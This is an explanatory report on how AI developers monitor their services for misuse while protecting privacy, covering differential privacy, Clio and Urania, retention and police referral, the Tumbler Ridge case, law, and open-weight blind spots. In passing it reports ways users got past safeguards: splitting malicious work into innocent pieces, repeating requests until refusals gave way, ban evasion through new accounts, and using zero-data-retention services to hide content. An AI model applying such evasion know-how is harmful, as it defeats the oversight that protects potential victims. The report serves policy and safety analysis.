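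For a simple count, a developer can meet this standard by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric around it. With scale 1/ε, noise z has probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|). One extra conversation changes the true count by 1, which changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

At ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10 and falls within about 30 of zero 95% of the time, because 10 × ln 20 ≈ 30.

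| True count | Published count, 95% range at ε = 0.1 | Published count, 95% range at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 | 4,997 to 5,003 |
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 0 to 6 |

If 5,000 conversations in a sample contained requests for help with phishing, noise at ε = 0.1 would change the figure by less than 1%. If only three contained requests for help with a biological weapon, the noise would obscure them. The published count would be 3 or more about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% if there had been no such requests.

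Every method of adding noise that meets the guarantee has this problem. If one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.1, three records can change it by at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, which is too little to reliably distinguish three cases from none. A developer could raise ε from 0.1 to 2, which would usually keep the noise within 1.5 cases, but one person's conversation could then make a result more than seven times as likely.

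### Urania and its successors

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, groups conversations much as Clio does but adds noise when it calculates the centre of each group. It also adds noise to the groups' sizes and skips those that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample from the group. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common words. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, not the conversations, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow its privacy instructions.

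This protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The score was 0.723 out of 1 at the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at the strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Models that compared individual summaries still rated Urania's as better in 62–70% of cases. A summary can evidently be clear and focused even when the system misses most other topics.

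The total ε across all parts of the process is at least 4 at the strongest setting and 16 at the weakest, so even the strongest setting gives far weaker protection than ε = 0.1. At ε = 16, the formal limit allows one conversation to make a result almost nine million times as likely. This is a worst case, and actual leaks are probably much smaller. But a developer that advertises "differential privacy" without publishing ε tells its users very little about how well their conversations are protected.

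The guarantee also covers each conversation separately. If someone has 50 conversations in the data, a limit of e^0.1 for each becomes e^5, or about 148, for all of them together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that protect everything a user has written.

In tests, some formal protection was better than none. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania running on Claude models, the cautious attack was right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. They chose these weak settings for the comparison and don't recommend them for real use.

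Developers have begun to use such methods on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for images from Google's Nano Banana model. OpenAI adds differentially private noise to its Signals figures, according to its *Data download*. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method, notes that earlier ones mostly publish each attribute separately. A reader might then learn how many conversations concern fraud and how many are in Spanish, but not how many of the Spanish conversations concern fraud.

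### Why rare misuse disappears

A minimum group size protects the privacy of a person planning a rare crime as well as that of a patient with a rare disease. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Clio would probably have put the conversations of the researcher who spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude in a large group about virology, where they would not stand out, or in a group too small to keep.

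A minimum group size can hide repeated misuse as well as single cases. In the previous section's example, one conversation in 100,000 was serious misuse. A sample of 250,000 would contain two or three such conversations, and a sample of a million would contain about ten. If the minimum is 50, Clio would not show them as a separate group in either sample. The developer would need a sample of about five million to expect 50, and those conversations would have to be similar enough for Clio to group them together. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially in future studies for outside researchers, which is sensible for privacy but will hide more small groups.

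Studying usage in aggregate helps developers find common misuse, coordinated campaigns and systematic errors in classifiers. It cannot replace targeted investigation of the few accounts that might do the most damage. If a published dataset contains no group of conversations about biological weapons, that is no evidence that nobody asked about them.

The groups that do appear can also exaggerate misuse. Anthropic explains in its appendix that Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear, and that Claude tends to choose the most harmful interpretation. For example, Claude may label advice about the law "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and is given no way to answer "nothing", it will report a fault in every one. Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how often harm occurs.

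### Access for outside researchers

Developers usually choose the questions when they study their own users. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel of Stanford complains that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for CDT, suggests that developers could publish statistics on use in sensitive fields such as health care, help users donate their conversations to researchers, and give researchers access to company records through clean rooms or differential privacy. Nicholas warns that access to the records carries the greatest privacy risk, and that competitors could use leaked conversations to copy a company's model.

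Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes that year's pilot of a cautious form of access, with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations per study to answer them. The researchers received only the resulting clusters and totals. Under their contracts, Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and anything that would help people break its rules, but the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

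Stanford studied how people work with Claude, Oxford studied how they feel while using it, and METR is measuring how much time it saves programmers. None of these studies was about misuse, but the data still showed some prohibited uses. Anthropic says it shared most of these and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. The groups it altered or removed made up about 3–4% of the conversations in each study.

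*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford paper, instead reports that Anthropic removed the conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. A reader could wrongly conclude that the remaining data contain no misuse. Anthropic has published the data from all three studies, so other researchers can check what they contain.

More seriously, the researchers could not check Claude's answers against the conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them. A developer could test for such errors without exposing anyone by adding a known number of invented conversations to the sample, including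 some about fraud, and telling the researchers how the system classified them.

Anthropic also chose groups it already knew and trusted. Marsh calls such arrangements, which researchers know from social media, "independence by permission". In 2024 Marsh and the research group AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people's prompts mentioned certain terms related to German state elections. Microsoft supplied some monthly totals, which rose from 2,000–4,000 prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. The researchers could not see what people were asking or refine their request. Marsh would like a permanent public service similar to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for particular terms.

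Safety records may be more useful for studying misuse than data on conversation topics. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) proposes giving auditors limited access, through a secure connection, to measurements that companies already collect, such as which filters a conversation triggered and what the system did next. Auditors could then check whether safeguards worked as a system card described, without seeing what users wrote.

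### Donated conversations

Researchers can avoid depending on developers by asking users directly to share their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts how the Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by offering free chatbots on a website for machine-learning enthusiasts. Users had to consent twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. WildChat now contains more than three million conversations, but its users are probably more technically skilled than most people. The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, has combined 24,521 conversations from seven such datasets. These conversations involve 5,000 users and 52 models, so researchers can compare services, which no single company's report allows.

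Users can also download their own history and give it to researchers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots, of which 145 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones. It warns of bias, since users choose what to share. This bias is especially serious for research on misuse, because a fraudster has no reason to donate the conversations in which he planned a fraud. Victims are more likely to donate conversations that reveal harm, such as chats with a persona on a fake dating app.

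### Consent and re-identification

Most people whose conversations appear in these studies never specifically agreed to take part. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised use, though they acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic limited METR's sample to users who had let the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the other two studies.

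Asking everyone for permission would respect users more, but it would ruin a study of misuse because people with something to hide would refuse. A reasonable compromise is for developers to ask permission for general research, and to measure misuse without it only if they announce this clearly, publish only totals and keep no new record of who was in the sample.

Even public conversations raise questions about consent. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from links that users had made public on five services. Someone who shares a link with a friend may not expect a researcher to copy the conversation into a permanent dataset.

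Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, warns that a model can infer someone's age or location from details that look harmless. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, a reader can work out that one conversation showed it.

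Anthropic gave the data from its pilot to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. This is reassuring about the data Anthropic released, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who plant conversations, so it cannot rule out the attack they describe.

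Neither an audit nor differential privacy removes the risk created by collecting conversations. Liu and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only what a developer publishes. A thief or a dishonest employee could still access the original conversations, and a government could demand them. A developer can reduce this risk by deleting the conversations once it has the totals and investigators no longer need the originals.

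The limits on a system can also change after users have come to rely on them. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues discussed how Clio might threaten civil liberties and wrote that it did not support analysis by geography. In 2026, the Stanford study's categories included geographic regions. Broad regions are unlikely to identify anyone and could help researchers see where a kind of fraud is spreading. But people who read the earlier assurance had no reason to expect the change, so developers should announce such changes before starting a study.

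## When should a developer keep, read or report individual conversations?

Grouped summaries like Clio's cannot show whether a particular customer is about to hurt someone. To find that out, a person has to read that customer's conversations and link them to a name, a payment card or a network address. This identifies the customer, whose privacy then depends on rules about who may see the records, how long the developer keeps them and what it may do with them.

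### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software looks for warning signs using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. When it flags an account or a conversation, trained staff read the exchange and the surrounding conversation, and consider the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

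The table divides this process into five steps and adds a sixth, linking accounts, which takes up much of the work in fraud and hacking cases. The retention periods in this table and the next come from the companies' privacy pages as of late 2025, and companies revise them often.

| Step | Who sees what | How long the record lasts | Protection for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Software scans messages, and no employee reads them | As long as the ordinary log; Anthropic keeps safety scores for up to seven years | None that the user can see |
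| Automated review | Another model reads the whole conversation | The same | Removes some false alarms before a person looks |
| Human review | A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and its context | Up to two years for flagged conversations at Anthropic | Limited access, secure systems, duties of confidentiality |
| Linking of accounts | Investigators compare payments, network addresses and activity across accounts | Usually unpublished | Almost none, because the other account holders don't know |
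| Ban | The user learns of the decision | Usually unpublished, but long enough to recognise the user's return | Appeal |
| Referral | Police see whatever the developer sends | Up to the police, because the developer cannot recall the file | Whatever the courts later provide |

Most protections for users come late in the review process. Users can't appeal until they are banned, and a user whom the reviewer clears may never learn that a stranger read their conversation.

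Linking accounts can also draw in people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application on poxviruses shared network addresses with a banned account farm. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also connected nine accounts to a small Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A link between two accounts is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that both users took part in the misuse.

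The three largest American developers differ most in how long they keep conversations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer conversations | Gone within 30 days of the user deleting them; kept up to five years if the user allows training on them | Gone within 30 days of the user deleting them, with legal and security exceptions | Deleted after 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity |
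| Flagged or reviewed conversations | Up to two years | No period given in the April post | Up to three years after human review, separated from the user's account |
| Human review | To enforce the usage policy, or with the user's consent | Trained staff assess flagged accounts | Trained reviewers, some of them contractors, read a selection |
| Police referral | Shares findings with authorities "where appropriate" | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | May disclose to prevent death or serious physical harm |

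Some of the longest retention periods exist for reasons other than safety. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users let it train on them, which also gives investigators a longer record. The copies Google keeps for three years are separate from the user's account, which protects privacy better but makes them less useful for investigating a particular person.

### Zero data retention

Hospitals, banks and law firms want zero data retention because they owe their clients confidentiality, and a thief, dishonest employee or court can't obtain a record that doesn't exist. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its customers with zero data retention.

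A developer can still run a classifier on these customers' requests while answering them, but it cannot later check what else a customer asked.

Anthropic describes one group that took advantage of this. Its investigators followed up the blocked grant application on the chikungunya virus and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its developers did some work through resold accounts outside that service, which may be how Anthropic learned so much about them. After the bans, the platform's customers kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention.

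Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention", along with checks on users and their institutions. The case is good evidence that zero data retention can hide dangerous work, but weaker evidence that keeping the data would have stopped it, since the operator was back within days of a ban that followed a full investigation. In two other cases, about venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic designed it to keep known weapons from novices. Stored conversations helped Anthropic understand those cases afterwards but did not prevent the work.

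Keeping conversations matters most when the harm is visible only across many sessions. An Iranian user who was building spying tools made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. The researcher who planned bird flu experiments also spread the work over several weeks and thousands of messages. A developer that kept conversations for only a day would miss the plan connecting the individual requests.

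A developer could apply different rules to different model abilities. It might offer zero data retention for legal work and ordinary programming, but not for virology. It could also store encrypted copies of conversations for 30 days and open them only if a classifier flags the account and two employees agree. Some customers could hold the logs themselves and produce them on request. This would suit a hospital, but it would be useless with a reseller like the one in the chikungunya case, who would control the evidence of his own misconduct.

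### Checking the customer

Identity checks give the developer information that conversations don't reliably contain. A message about a virus looks much the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Anthropic argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to provide frontier biological abilities. Once an institution has confirmed a virologist's project, the developer has less reason to read her conversations whenever she mentions a pathogen.

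A virologist who verifies her identity gives up her anonymity, and the developer acquires a list of people who work with dangerous pathogens. The developer should store her identity documents separately, so that a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation sees "verified virologist" and not her passport. Independent researchers and scientists at little-known universities may also struggle to qualify for verification, even if their work is harmless.

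The checks have to go beyond what users say about themselves. According to Anthropic, a user in China who was designing an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Within weeks of the ban, the operator of the virology platform was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Confirmation from an employer is harder to fake than a name and a payment card, though it helps little if the employer is running the weapons programme.

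### A search without a suspect

Anthropic also ran a broader 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic reports that some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the same work could serve medicine or weapons, though even those were not necessarily misuse.

Anthropic selected these users because of their institutions, not because of anything they had individually done. A plant geneticist at a state university could therefore have had unpublished results examined by a foreign company that shares intelligence with governments. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected activity to an institution, whether people or models read the conversations, or what happened to the records of the civilian projects.

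Anthropic doesn't serve many of these users' countries, and it banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions. Breaking an access rule justifies closing an account, but it is a much weaker reason for studying someone's research.

Anthropic withheld the names, institutions and countries of the scientists in its published cases, warning that identifying them could expose them to harm. It also wrote that it does not assert that they intended harm. In the chikungunya case it shared its findings with government authorities, but it does not say whether those findings included names. It also argues that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that help others prepare for biological threats. That may well be true, but then a log kept to prevent abuse can also become a source of foreign intelligence, and users who accept monitoring for abuse have not obviously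 agreed to that.

Still, a search like this can find dangerous programmes that no single flagged message would reveal. In a less intrusive version, a model would first sort the projects by topic, without names. Employees would then open only those above a written danger threshold, and the developer would delete its working copies of the others within days. Anthropic may have taken some of these precautions. It deserves credit for disclosing that the search found mostly civilian science, but it should also publish how many accounts it examined and how many a person read.

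### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five pupils and a staff member at a school. DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged extensive activity that June by a user describing scenarios that involved gun violence, and employees debated whether to notify the police. The Decoder, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees took part and that some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not refer the case to the police.

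OpenAI gave its reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered a ban and a referral, but had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had also worried about reporting too many people. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that sues OpenAI, cites the company's statement that unannounced police visits could distress young people.

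OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, as a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that the attacker had got around its ban with a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

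People still disagree about how alarming the June conversations were. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that Mother Jones published a vivid account of the chats in September without disclosing its sources. Until a court or an official inquiry examines the full record, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers misapplied their threshold or the threshold itself was wrong.

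The courts may settle some of this. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, counts seven lawsuits from victims and families in April and 30 more in September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that British Columbia filed its own on 21 September over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities. The province wants to recover its costs and seeks an order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that executives decided only to close the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. 정 points out that an apology does not establish liability, and nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack.

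The word "imminent" was probably part of the problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who correctly sensed danger in June could have concluded that it was not imminent. Requiring a threat to be imminent works much better for a bomb threat for tomorrow than for an obsession that develops over months.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary says that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company refers an account, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automatic thresholds. Yet the April post still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, and OpenAI has not published an example showing how an account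 like this one would now qualify.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months" earlier, so the revision was probably under way before the shooting. If the company had applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have found this one in time. Any developer that loosens its criteria should recheck its recent bans, which is a good reason to keep records of serious bans longer than ordinary conversations.

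### The arguments for and against telling the police

Banning a person who is planning violence does little to stop them, and it may remove the one place where somebody could see the plan developing. If the developer reports the person, the police can visit, check for weapons and combine the report with what they already know. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge had left warning signs elsewhere online, according to The Decoder, and no single company could have put them together.

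OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and thinks cases like this show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would at least take the decision away from managers who are also thinking about the company's reputation. But if a developer can be punished for each threat it misses and never for a false report, it will report almost every possible threat, and serious violence is rare enough that most of the people reported would be harmless.

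A false or exaggerated report can do serious damage. On 30 October OpenAI disclosed making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) examines a case that the company cited as evidence that referrals help. OpenAI had passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his conditional release on 13 August, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

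The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. The man's lawyer also argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he was answering the model's questions, writing fiction with it or pressing it for a plan. A referral should include enough of both sides of the conversation to show which of these was happening. He was arrested around 20 June, so this case was not one of the 200.

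Civil-liberties objections also apply to users who are never reported. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot for fear of a police visit, and so miss its suggestion to call a crisis line. A novelist may avoid asking for help with a murder scene. Others may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no reviewer can see their conversations. People with something to hide are among the most likely to switch, though nobody has good figures on how often this happens.

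Another concern is that company referrals could give the police what they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for conversation content in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 such requests and only one of ten emergency requests. The company now makes more referrals on its own initiative in three months than governments made requests for content in six. American investigators generally need a warrant to demand stored messages, whereas a referral depends on the company's judgement alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), objects more broadly that AI companies have to make such "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

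### What the law allows

American law leaves developers a lot of discretion. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain providers may give customers' messages to the government. An exception permits, but does not require, disclosure if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury makes it necessary. It is also uncertain how far a law written for email and stored files covers chatbot conversations.

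US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI sends these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them before passing them to the police. A similar clearing house for threats of violence could employ specialists, identify the right local police force to call and compare reports from several companies. However, it would also hold sensitive records on many people who had committed no crime.

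The families' lawsuits raise the question of whether developers have a duty to warn. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The comparison is imperfect because a developer has no clinician in the conversation and often no named victim. But a developer may have months of messages, and in the families' case its employees had recognised the danger.

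A law requiring developers to search conversations for crime would face a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company that searches on the government's orders may count as a government agent. A court could then exclude the evidence the company found.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for reading or sharing personal data. Protecting someone's life can provide one. Companies also may not keep data longer than their purpose requires, which makes it hard to justify storing everyone's conversations for years in case one proves useful. The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely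 to happen. That is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. It is unclear whether a private chat with a model counts as hosting. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

Developers may therefore face legal trouble whatever they do. 정 observes that under Korean law a company may be accused of negligence if it stays silent, and may have to defend itself under privacy law if it reports a user. A company that reviews conversations may also bear more responsibility than one that doesn't, which would give developers a reason not to review them. Legislators could remove much of this incentive by protecting companies from liability when they follow a published procedure in good faith, but not when they ignore it.

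### Do the usual limits work?

A severity threshold should depend on the kind of harm. For violence, a developer could ask how credible the threat is and how many people it endangers, and act faster if the threat is imminent without requiring imminence before it acts. The June account might then have led to a referral, or at least a call to a specialist. For the fraud on the building firm, a quick warning to the firm or its bank would help more than a police report. The virologists are a harder case because their projects could be both lawful and dangerous. Withdrawing access and asking their institution to verify the work would usually be a more proportionate first response than treating them as suspects.

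A single short retention period would fail in both the bird flu and the Tumbler Ridge cases. It would be better for a developer to delete ordinary conversations after about 30 days and keep flagged ones until a reviewer has assessed them. If the reviewer clears the user, the developer would delete the flagged copy soon afterwards. The developer would keep records of serious bans for a year or two to recognise returning users and recheck old decisions. A patient conspirator could still spread a plan over several months without raising a flag, but the alternative is to store everyone's conversations to catch a very few people.

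Access logs, which record who opened a conversation, when and why, are cheap and deter employees from browsing. They work only if somebody outside the investigating team checks them. 정 also recommends recording the grounds for each decision and who approved it, in a form that nobody can change later. Such a record could have shown who decided not to call the police, which is one of the main disputed questions about Tumbler Ridge.

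The rules for notifying people have to be flexible. Telling the Brazilian farmer about OpenAI's referral at once could have endangered his son, and warning a spy early would ruin an investigation. The developer could delay notice for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and extend it only if the authorities give a reason. People whom a reviewer has cleared probably don't need an individual message, which might alarm them more than it helped, but they should be able to find out about the review if they ask.

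Appeals are a poor remedy for mistaken referrals to the police. A developer can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but no appeal to OpenAI could have given the farmer back his 54 days. Before contacting the police, a developer should therefore have a second reviewer argue for the innocent explanation, with access to both sides of the conversation. In an emergency, this review could take minutes.

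Only publication lets outsiders see whether the other limits work. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. A useful report would give separate counts of the accounts flagged by software, read by a person, cleared by reviewers, and banned or referred by the company. It would also give the number of referrals that the police later found groundless, as far as the company can find out. The developer could combine the figures for small countries to avoid identifying anyone.

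## What can be learned about misuse that developers' records do not show?

A developer can review only the conversations that pass through its own systems. A fraudster can avoid those systems by running a model himself, or can use them for only a small part of his plan. Evidence of the rest has to come from victims, investigators and the companies whose computers he used.

### Four blind spots

| Blind spot | What the developer sees | Who may see more |
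|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run privately | Nothing after the download | The hosting company, if the user rents servers |
| Model that another company serves | That company's account, and perhaps its customers' requests without their names | The app maker or cloud company |
| Resold or stolen access | The requests, under the wrong person's name | The reseller, or the account's real owner |
| Work split among several providers | One harmless-looking part | Nobody, until someone compares the records |

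*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why open-weight models are hard to oversee. Monitoring, classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model, so the developer permanently loses these safeguards when it releases the weights. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

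Someone who runs a model privately may still need another company's computers. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, these take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A fraudster would probably pay a company that runs the model for its customers, and that company would receive his requests. If he rented a bare server and installed the model himself, the cloud company would normally see only his payment details and how heavily the machine was being used.

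Even a closed model often reaches people through another company. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The learners were customers of Duolingo, which was in turn OpenAI's customer. A swindler using a writing app built this way is one of thousands of people behind the app maker's single account, so the developer may need the app maker's help to ban him.

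Resellers cause a similar problem because unrelated customers share an account, as in Anthropic's poxvirus case. Stolen access can be worse, because the developer sees a long-standing customer with a valid payment card and may assume that a request for attack code comes from the security engineer who owns the account.

The fraudster who targeted the building firm could also have split the job among several models. One company's model could have copied the finance director's style, another's could have written the call script, and an open-weight model could have built a fake website. Each company would have seen only a task that honest customers also request. The dating-app studio also used several companies' models, but Anthropic could describe the operation because Claude wrote most of the messages.

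### How capable are the models outside developers' view?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day a public closed model reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

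The gap can differ for a particular kind of misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. AISI had earlier measured four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened again. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

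A model six months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates, so an attacker could have used the fixes to find the flaws and attack those users. If the attacker ran the model on his own servers, no AI company would have had a record of what he did.

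Fraud and propaganda need much less ability than this. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. A year-old model can write a convincing payment email, so the gap gives practically no protection against fraud.

The safeguards on open-weight models did little to slow the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. NIST found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models NIST compared it with, which implies that it blocked some. Both results can be correct if the questions differed. NIST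 adds that users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

All these figures describe what people could do unobserved, not how many people do it. They still make closed developers' threat reports more useful. What people tried with the best closed models half a year ago is a reasonable forecast of what others can now try with open-weight models without risking a ban.

### Traces of an attack

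Unlike developers' logs, victims' reports cover attacks regardless of which model the attacker used, but victims often don't know that a model was involved. Insurers may have better figures for losses, since a firm that makes a claim has to document them. But insurers see only customers whose policies cover the loss, and they have little reason to find out which model was involved once they know how the money left the account.

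Malware can contain direct evidence that an attacker used a model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a program named LAMEHUG that sent written requests to an open-weight model from Alibaba and then ran the commands it received. The requests went through Hugging Face, so analysts could identify both the model and a company that might have records. Such evidence is strong but rare, because most attackers who use a model can have it write the malware in advance, and the finished code seldom shows that a model wrote it.

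A sample of malware doesn't prove that anyone used it in an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran an open-weight OpenAI model. Researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype.

Investigators can also study an attacker's servers and network traffic, as Google's threat-intelligence group does. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This is good evidence of AI use from outside the developers' records, but it doesn't necessarily show which model the attacker used, because open-source agent software can also send requests to a closed model.

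Police who seize a fraudster's laptop may find a downloaded model, drafts of scam emails and accounts with several AI providers, which together show the whole plan. But they seize few laptops, often long after the crime, and the cases they solve probably involve less careful criminals. Police statistics would be more useful if officers recorded whether they had looked for evidence of AI use and whether they had found any.

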